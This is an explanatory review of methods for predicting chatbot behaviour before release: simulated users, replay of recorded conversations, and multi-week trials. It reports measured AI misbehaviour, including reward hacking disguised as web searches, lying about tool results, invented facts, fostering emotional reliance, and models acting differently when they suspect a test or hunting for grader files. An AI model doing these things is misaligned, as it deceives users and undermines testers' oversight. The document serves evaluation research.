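Some tests use a language model both to play the user and to judge how well the conversation went. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants, about the same conversations. On a scale from 0 to 2, it rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than they did. It also gave higher ratings for whether the customer would use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

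Participants often disagreed with the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it, and thought that a third of those that passed were failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the check, which can reject a valid solution because it isn't the expected one. But a participant may also not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order. A real customer would find out when the parcel arrived, so a fault in a single short conversation can take days or weeks to surface.

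A grader that is too generous can still put chatbots in the right order. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for maths tutoring or for help writing something such as an email. Both the people and GPT-4o rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers divided the conversations on each task into 27 groups, by model and by difficulty or type of document, and compared how the two sets of ratings ranked the groups. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

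The correlation was lower when GPT-4o also played the user, because the conversations were different. With simple instructions, it was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. That may be enough to tell a good tutor from a very bad one, but rankings of two similar models could easily be wrong.

### Asking the simulator to behave like a person

The simplest remedy is to instruct the simulator to behave more like real people. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the simulator showed no more frustration than before. Its overall score for similarity to real people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

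When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite words sparingly, its results moved closer to those of participants in India and Kenya and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated users Indian names and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving them Kenyan names and a home in Nairobi increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

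Models can also be less cooperative than real people. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of ten awkward behaviours and told it to include them as often as they occurred in the earlier part of the meeting. When it wrote one turn at a time, its cooperation score dropped to 1.3, compared with 5.7 for real speakers. When it wrote 30 turns at once, the instruction had almost no effect and the score was 9.4. A tester who adjusts the instructions until a simulator seems realistic may therefore have to adjust them again after changing how it generates the conversation.

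### Copying particular people

Dou and colleagues had more success by giving each simulated user a profile of a real user. The profile could cover what a student already knew, how long their messages were, and how they reacted to the tutor's suggestions. The correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. Simulated students wrote about 90 words per message without a profile and about 24 with one, while real students wrote about 16. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, and a real one cost $5.33.

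More detailed profiles did not always help. For tutoring, a profile covering only how the student interacted worked better than a full one, and GPT-4o followed the interaction instructions less closely as the researchers added other instructions.

A more serious problem for forecasting is that GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then had to imitate. The profile could therefore contain traces of how that conversation went, such as the student struggling with a particular concept. Before releasing a model, a developer has profiles only of people who used earlier models. Dou and colleagues used their profiles to rate newer models, including GPT-5, but had no ratings from people for comparison.

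Two real people can also have very different experiences with the same chatbot. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than one point in 42% of cases. In 35% of tutoring cases, only one of the two got the right answer. A test therefore needs many different user profiles, even to describe one model on one task.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tried to simulate individual people. They had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, for items such as a monitor or an outfit for a wedding. The participants first answered a long survey about their income, habits and personality. The researchers combined these answers with their observations of each person's shopping and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeat the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

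The twins exchanged about as many messages with Rufus as the people did, and usually made the same decision about whether to buy. Their predictions of that decision scored 0.9 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real purchases the twins predicted with the share of predicted purchases that were real. A high score was easier to get because the tasks encouraged people to choose a product. If 82% of them did, a twin that always bought something would also score 0.9.

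Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as the person they were copying. This is a harsh test, because Amazon sells so many monitors that even two people with the same tastes might rarely agree. But the twins' steps also had little in common with those of the people they were copying, even though their opening questions were somewhat similar. The twins may be good enough to show how a group of shoppers uses Rufus, but they can't predict what a particular customer will do.

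### Training simulators on real conversations

Developers can also train a model to write the user's side of a conversation, instead of asking an assistant to play the user. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that developers had fine-tuned to play users or to sound more human. On the similarity score out of 100, CoSER-8B got 67.2, UserLM-8B 62.0, HumanLike-7B 59.8 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored higher than all four, at 71.2.

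The agent succeeded less often with all four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so the lower success rate doesn't show that they solve the problem of simulated customers being too easy. UserLM-8B sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. It also sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and included nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers. HumanLM-opinion's name suggests that it was developed for opinions rather than customer service, so its low score on these tasks may not indicate how well it would work for other uses.

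UserLM did much better in Liu and colleagues' comparison, coming closest to real users on most measures. On a scale where 0 means simulated and real users gave the same mix of feedback, it scored 6.7, while the other six simulators scored between 25.4 and 45.4. UserLM's developers trained it on the real ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, and Liu and colleagues drew some of their test conversations from the same collection, which they acknowledge gives UserLM an advantage. They also followed the developers' advice to regenerate any message that was shorter than 3 words, longer than 25, or a repeat of an earlier one, so some of UserLM's realism came from rules outside the model.

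UserLM had the best overall results, but its vocabulary was much less varied than people's. When it played job applicants, it left out the past clients and colleagues that real applicants mentioned. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when choosing a brand name, but UserLM didn't reproduce this difference, so testers should be careful about using it for emotional conversations.

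Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,450 excerpts from real meetings and debates. When it wrote one turn at a time, it scored 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for cooperation, almost the same as the real speakers' 5.2 and 5.7. These scores didn't reflect a problem visible in the transcripts, where the simulated speakers kept repeating themselves and agreeing with what someone had just said. The researchers tried a setting that penalises words the model has already used, but it didn't reduce the repetition much.

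Such repetition would be a serious problem in a long test. If a simulated user runs out of new things to write after 30 turns of a 300-turn test, the remaining 270 turns will mostly show how the chatbot responds to repetition. Kamoi and colleagues' continuations stop at 30 turns, so they don't show how much worse the repetition gets after that.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training a simulator on one set of human conversations and testing it with different users and tasks. They kept their own 451 participants' conversations out of any training to keep the comparison fair. They recommend that developers who can't wait for a better simulator compare versions broadly with simulated users, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

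### Weeks instead of minutes

None of these six studies tests whether simulated users change over weeks as people do. In the three studies that report a time, participants spent roughly 20 to 40 minutes on the tasks. Dou and colleagues leave conversations spread over several sessions to future work. Seshadri and colleagues expect individual and cultural differences in style to matter more in longer interactions, which would make their simulated users less accurate in them, but they didn't test this.

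Over weeks, real users are likely to diverge from simulated ones partly because people stop using products that annoy them. Suppose half of a chatbot's new users find it frustrating, and each week 10% of the frustrated users leave but only 2% of the contented ones do. After 12 weeks, about 28% of the frustrated users and 78% of the contented ones remain, so the frustrated share has fallen from half to about a quarter. Simulated users who are rarely frustrated have little reason to leave, and most tests don't let them. By the third month, the simulated group would contain a different mix of users from the real one, even if every conversation were realistic.

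To find out whether simulated users change as people do, researchers could follow a group of real users for three months and build a simulated copy of each one from the first week's conversations. They could then simulate the remaining weeks and compare the copies' behavior with what the people did. If researchers instead extended Dou and colleagues' method by updating each copy's profile every week, the changes would come from the real data, and the comparison wouldn't show whether the simulator could have predicted them.

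The researchers would also have to look at more than the average change. Suppose 200 people rate how much they depend on a chatbot from 0 to 10. Over three months, 20 people's ratings rise by 4 points and the other 180 people's don't change, so the average rises by 0.4. A simulator in which everyone's rating rises by 0.4 would match the average but contain no one who had become seriously dependent. A simulator in which nobody changes would be right about 90% of the people but miss every case the developer wanted to find. So the useful measures are how many of the 20 the simulator identifies and how many of the other 180 it wrongly includes.

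A three-month comparison like this would be worthwhile if developers could then use the same simulator for the next model. To find out, researchers would have to follow people through at least one change of model and check whether the simulator still predicted how those people changed.

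## Replaying recorded conversations with a new model

Replay uses messages that real people have already written, which avoids the trouble with simulated users. OpenAI's version, deployment simulation, is the best documented because Williams and colleagues compared its forecasts with what the models later did in ChatGPT.

### The five steps

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in service. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
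2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, including any the audit found, and count how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

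When replay samples individual messages, a conversation with 150 user messages has 150 times as many chances of being selected as a conversation with one. Replay can therefore test a model deep into a long conversation without anyone waiting for a new one, as long as people have already had conversations that long.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, all with "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, employees, temporary chats, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file, such as one where someone uploaded a blood test and asked what it meant.

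Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, help with violence, or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation. All 20 kinds are fairly rare. The most common in GPT-5.4 was inventing facts, at 322 per 100,000 replies.

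### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The researchers made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what replay would have predicted. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they looked at the real outcomes. The study's main results use the second set, but anyone deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first.

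The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's older method of difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the method wrongly predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older method in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate hardly changed, replay was right in 20 and the older method in 16.

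Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. Invented facts, for example, are about 70 times as common as extremist content. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay, compared with about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

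Williams and colleagues made that second comparison formally. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the graders find *K* cases in *N* real replies, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower score is better. Replay scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no support for the researchers' hypothesis that replay would do better. A few categories decided the result. Replay's error on invented facts cost it more than its whole deficit, while its success with lying about tools nearly made up for that error.

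| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was closer than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of more than 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed by less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that the large changes matter most for a decision about release. That is reasonable, but developers don't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Picking those categories afterwards also biases the comparison against the no-change forecast, which by definition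 is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each.

A developer would have to start with the forecasts of a large change. Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 5 of them. In the other 3 (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking), replay predicted a large fall but the rate rose.

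Replay can consistently underestimate how often a model produces disallowed content. It estimated 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one removes some of this bias, which is probably one reason replay predicted whether rates would rise or fall better than it predicted the rates themselves. Replay's forecast was too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

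The wrong prediction about emotional reliance is the most worrying one for failures that surface slowly. Replay predicted that the rate of replies encouraging dependence would fall slightly from GPT-5.2, but it rose by a factor of about 2.5. This rate doesn't measure how many users became dependent, but a developer relying on replay would have had no warning to investigate further.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors are roughly ten times larger.

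The evidence that replay forecasts rates better than the older method is also weaker than the count of 6 categories out of 9 suggests. With the forecasts from before release, an advantage as large as replay's would have arisen by chance about 13% of the time if the two methods were equally good. With the revised forecasts, the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% after the researchers fixed a mistake that had handicapped the older method. They publish all three figures and don't claim the last as a confirmed result.

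### Finding calculator hacking and misjudging its frequency

Replay can reveal a fault that never occurred in the recorded conversations, because the new model writes the replies. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write new replies in recorded GPT-5 conversations, the automated audit found calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for passing off sums done in the browser tool as web searches. This behavior appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted.

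But they ran this audit when they already knew about the fault, which was fairly common. They call the result limited evidence that an audit would catch other faults. The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new misbehaviour in real traffic, so they could not use it to test whether replay catches unfamiliar faults.

Replay later underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain an error that large, because in 200,000 replies, about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, the real rate would produce about 70 cases and the forecast rate only 3 or 4. An error like this can also cause the audit to miss a new fault, since the researchers trust the audit only if the fault occurs at least ten times. If GPT-5.4 had been the first model to show calculator hacking, the audit might well have missed it.

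### Test conditions and changing traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the test system differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once these existed. This removed the difference in conversations, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the test system.

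Suppose a fault occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gives a rate of 10, and replaying it on GPT-5.2's conversations gives 12. The test system divides the rate by 4, and the older conversations multiply it by 1.2. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of about 3.3 rather than 4.

In the real data, the test system caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better, but they haven't yet shown this with another release.

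These results are encouraging about distribution shift, at least over short periods. The conversations with GPT-5.2 ended in January and those with GPT-5.4 took place in March, and the change in traffic between them mattered less than the software did. The comparison spans only two months, one product and one series of models, so it is weak evidence about shift over a year.

A typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between that model and its successor, but the reverse was true for the misbehaviours that varied most. The researchers had drawn their conversations from the whole time each model was in service, hoping a longer window would even out seasonal swings. They now think using only the latest weeks might have worked better.

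A developer can keep replay tests up to date by repeating them every few weeks with new conversations, but by then the model is already in use, and the developer can grade its real replies instead.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. According to OpenAI, it has already influenced the results of tests that infer a model's values from its behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, testers will miss the fault, and it will appear in real use.

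Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each traditional kind of test as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones. When it mislabelled a real conversation, this was often because the user was trying out the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

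Traditional tests are easy to spot because of their format. Some pose exam-style questions, and others ask for a file called solution.py. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes how models can respond to such tests. In a test of DNA design, Reflection's Beam model searched its workspace for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, but found nothing that helped.

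Williams and colleagues also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning. In tests for scheming and reward hacking, the model wrote that it was probably in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about who might be checking its work, and how, in 62% to 76% of those test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

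GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this comparison, which is the easiest case, because a new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, close to the 2.2 in real use. These counts miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

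It is less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its actions. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and looked for signs of suspicion in their reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. That fits the worry that models behave better when they suspect a test, but a plainly dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, the model reasoned that refusing was probably the expected response, then that pouring the liquid probably was, and poured it.

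Replay can't help when the task itself reveals that it is a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models, so a model has good reason to suspect a test however realistic the surroundings. For the same reason, there are no recordings of such work to replay. LURE, a method described in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), partly addresses this by adding an invented test question to the end of a recording of real work by an AI agent.

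### Replaying work that uses tools

In an ordinary chat, the model needs only the text so far to write its next reply. An AI agent that writes software may need hundreds of steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests over the network, and each step depends on what the last one returned. A tester can't restore the internet to its state at the time of the recording. Running an unreleased model on live systems is dangerous, because it could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

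OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the tools. When the agent under test asks for the contents of a file, the tool simulator writes what it thinks the file would contain. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's own employees used Codex. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat an old result when the new model made the same request
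- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of real tool requests and responses from other sessions
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the results were by comparing one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and choosing which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

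The result is strong, but it comes from one judge. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge and simulator may overlook the same mistakes, and the researchers had tuned both over eight rounds. The original session also becomes less useful when the new model acts differently from its predecessor. When the new model tries something its predecessor never tried, perhaps because it is more capable, the replay depends most on the simulator's guesses, and new kinds of fault are also most likely.

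The researchers also found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when continuing its own recorded sessions with simulated tools as it had in real use. They made forecasts for GPT-5.5, which was more misaligned in most categories, but they don't report how those forecasts compared with its real use.

Models can suspect that their tools are simulated. The *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran several models in entirely invented environments. Most of them considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. OpenAI's simulator had real records to copy from, so it may well be more convincing, but a long session gives a model many chances to notice something odd.

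### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only a chatbot's developer has its recent conversations. To test what an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection comes from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

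The gap between 2.44 and 1.75 roughly measures how much worse the results are when the replayed conversations are old and unrepresentative. It combines both effects, because WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's and wrote two or three years earlier. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users are overrepresented in WildChat. A newer release runs to July 2025, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), but leaves out conversations that a filter marked as toxic, which are probably where disallowed content is most likely.

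Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where WildChat fails, using five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, though a few extreme misses could account for much of that difference. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat is therefore of little use to an outside auditor looking for faults that appear late in long conversations.

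Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes it harder to judge whether the model knew that a statement was false. Without the reasoning, the average error for this sort of misbehaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat messages. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, a tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation Sheahan and Carroll offer is that both methods may mostly be measuring everyday faults, such as overconfidence and carelessness with instructions. This seems at least as likely as the possibility that ordinary messages can reveal dangerous tendencies. An OpenAI model did the judging, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured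 OpenAI's models.

No other developer seems to have published forecasts like OpenAI's and checked them against its own traffic. Almost all the evidence for forecasting with replay therefore comes from OpenAI, which developed the method and tested it on its own models.

### When the user never answers

Replay leaves out the user's response to the new reply, which matters a good deal in real work with AI agents. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users pointed out a mistake in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. Replay can't show whether a corrected model fixes the mistake, argues or pretends to have fixed it, unless the recording happens to contain a similar correction.

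Williams and colleagues tried simulating several more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. They don't give details, but the result is plausible for average rates. Suppose 2% of replies come late in long conversations, and that a fault there occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies if the new model wrote all the earlier replies but only 5 times if the old model did. Replay would then understate the overall rate by 0.1 per 100,000, which is too little to detect in a sample of 200,000, even though the fault would be twice as common in late replies as the test suggested.

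There is some direct evidence that the earlier replies matter. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users held conversations with models in which the right answer depends on everything said so far. In one, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows, request by request, into a system for several shops with live updates and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a timetable to build it all within a couple of months, and the model should say that this is unrealistic.

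Chen and colleagues picked scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed. They gave the failing model the passing model's whole conversation and asked it only for the final reply. It then passed 62.5% of the time. When they gave the passing model the failing model's conversation, it failed 60.4% of the time. Models that received their own earlier conversations never changed result, so chance can't explain the switches.

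The test used simulated users and cases chosen because the models disagreed, so these percentages don't carry over to ChatGPT. Overall pass rates were also fairly close, at 32.5% when a model wrote only the final reply and 36.5% when it held the whole conversation. This fits Williams and colleagues' results, since the average can stay about the same even if many individual conversations would have gone differently. Replay can mislead a developer when a new model gives in more easily than its predecessor. The new model continues conversations in which the older model had already pushed back, so it looks firmer than it is.

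The effect on comparisons between models may be smaller. *TurnWise* (2026) found that putting a weaker model's replies into the history changed the scores but usually not the order of the models. This may help explain why replay predicts the direction of a change better than the rate of a behavior. Live conversation is still better for finding new faults. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), testing over several turns always found failures that single-turn testing had missed, even when its success rate was not higher.

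### New abilities and rare faults

Recorded conversations can't include requests that people make only because a new model can do something new. Suppose a company gives its chatbot the ability to send emails. In the recordings, users only ask for drafts, so replay tests whether the drafts are good. No recorded user writes "tell everyone I'm running late", so replay won't reveal that the chatbot would send that to the user's entire address book. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay works when a model's abilities jump suddenly.

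Developers can write such requests themselves or have simulated users produce them. But they would again have to guess how often real users would make them, until they could measure this in the first weeks of real use.

Replaying conversations can miss rare faults if the sample is too small. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a test of 200,000 replies would produce one case on average, and none 37% of the time. Because a million replayed conversations would probably miss a one-in-10-million catastrophe, Williams and colleagues recommend keeping targeted tests for such failures.

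More computing power and more recordings would help find rare faults, but they wouldn't reveal how the new model changes its users. The people in the recordings may have spent months getting used to the old model, and their messages would reflect that. Replay shows how the new model would answer those messages before it has had any effect on the people who wrote them.

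## Studies that follow people for weeks or months

To find out how a chatbot changes its users, researchers have to recruit people, have them use it for weeks, and question them along the way. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people to chatbots at random so that the groups should differ only in which chatbot they use.

A comparison group matters because people's answers change over a few weeks anyway. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week reported less loneliness after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, probably because answering the same questions every day changes people's answers. The chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it left out anyone who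 quit because the chatbot wasn't helping.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people become attached to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. The researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and added a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it wrote. At full strength (λ = 1), the pattern made the model joke, claim to have feelings and show interest in the user. At λ = −1, it made the model cold and formal. The researchers also tested λ = −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

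In one study, 2,028 adults in the UK each talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the rest government policy. The chatbot could remember earlier conversations for half the participants.

After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, so a one-day test would have overstated the lasting advantage almost threefold. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from rising ratings of the cold versions.

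Other differences between the groups grew. People who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and felt more comfortable confiding in it.

| Difference, in points out of 100 | Early in the trial | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, warm minus cold versions | 11 | 4 |
| Reliance, emotional minus policy topics | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Comfort with confiding, emotional minus policy topics | 4.2 | 9.3 |

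A one-week trial would have shown the direction of the last two effects, but only about 70% of the four-week difference in reliance and 45% of the difference in confiding. The four weeks of data also don't show where either difference would have stopped growing.

The main measure of attachment was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions of the chatbot than with the cold ones. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. A two-week trial might have produced the same jump in its second week. Researchers could check this by ending the trial on different dates for different people.

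Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. In 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

Sadness rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would have fitted the pattern by chance. The 23% is therefore not the share of people who were becoming dependent. Comparing the warm and cold versions is more informative because the same coincidences affect both groups.

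A month of use did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health, whichever version they used. People who discussed emotional matters ended up very slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

### A warmer chatbot is not a faster test

The results of Kirk and colleagues suggest that testers couldn't speed up attachment by making a chatbot extremely warm. Attachment, enjoyment and the wish for AI company in future all peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at full strength. People may find excessive displays of emotion from a machine off-putting.

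A tester who tried only λ = 1 would therefore underestimate the attachment that a milder chatbot causes, and could not correct the error with a single acceleration factor. This matters for ordinary products. The researchers estimate that the median chatbot model released in 2025 was about as warm as their version would be at λ = 0.28, which is closer to the peak than either extreme is.

### Three weeks of agreement

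In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot that took their side, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with different instructions. People in the chatbot groups had twelve conversations of 7 to 20 turns over three weeks. They discussed dilemmas in which they had done or were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

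Participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from friends or family. People generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so a one-week trial would probably have found it.

People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The effect seems to have come from comparing the chatbot with other people, because participants who felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them were less satisfied with those people.

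The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results compare one kind of chatbot with another. They can't show whether using a neutral chatbot for three weeks also changed people's social lives.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found related effects after a single conversation. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further. These effects, 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, were about as large as those in the three-week trial. A developer could therefore have found an early sign of the problem without running a three-week trial, although the experiment did not measure whether the expectation would last or affect relationships.

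Another result from the trial conflicts with the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues. In the trial's sycophantic and neutral groups, people felt slightly more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. In the four-week study, a similar measure fell by 1.7 points out of 100 per week, and fell faster with the warm versions. *Tailored to you* (2026), which compared personalised and ordinary chatbots, found that people in every group felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent and useful over successive sessions.

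Several differences between the studies could explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined feeling understood with feeling connected. The studies also used different models, and half of the people in the four-week study were debating policy. It isn't possible to tell which of these differences matters, so a developer shouldn't assume that a different chatbot will follow the curve from one trial.

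### A day of heavy use and a month of light use

If the same amount of chat had the same effect on people whether they did it in a day or over a month, the engineers' condition of reciprocity would hold, and researchers could shorten a month-long trial to a weekend.

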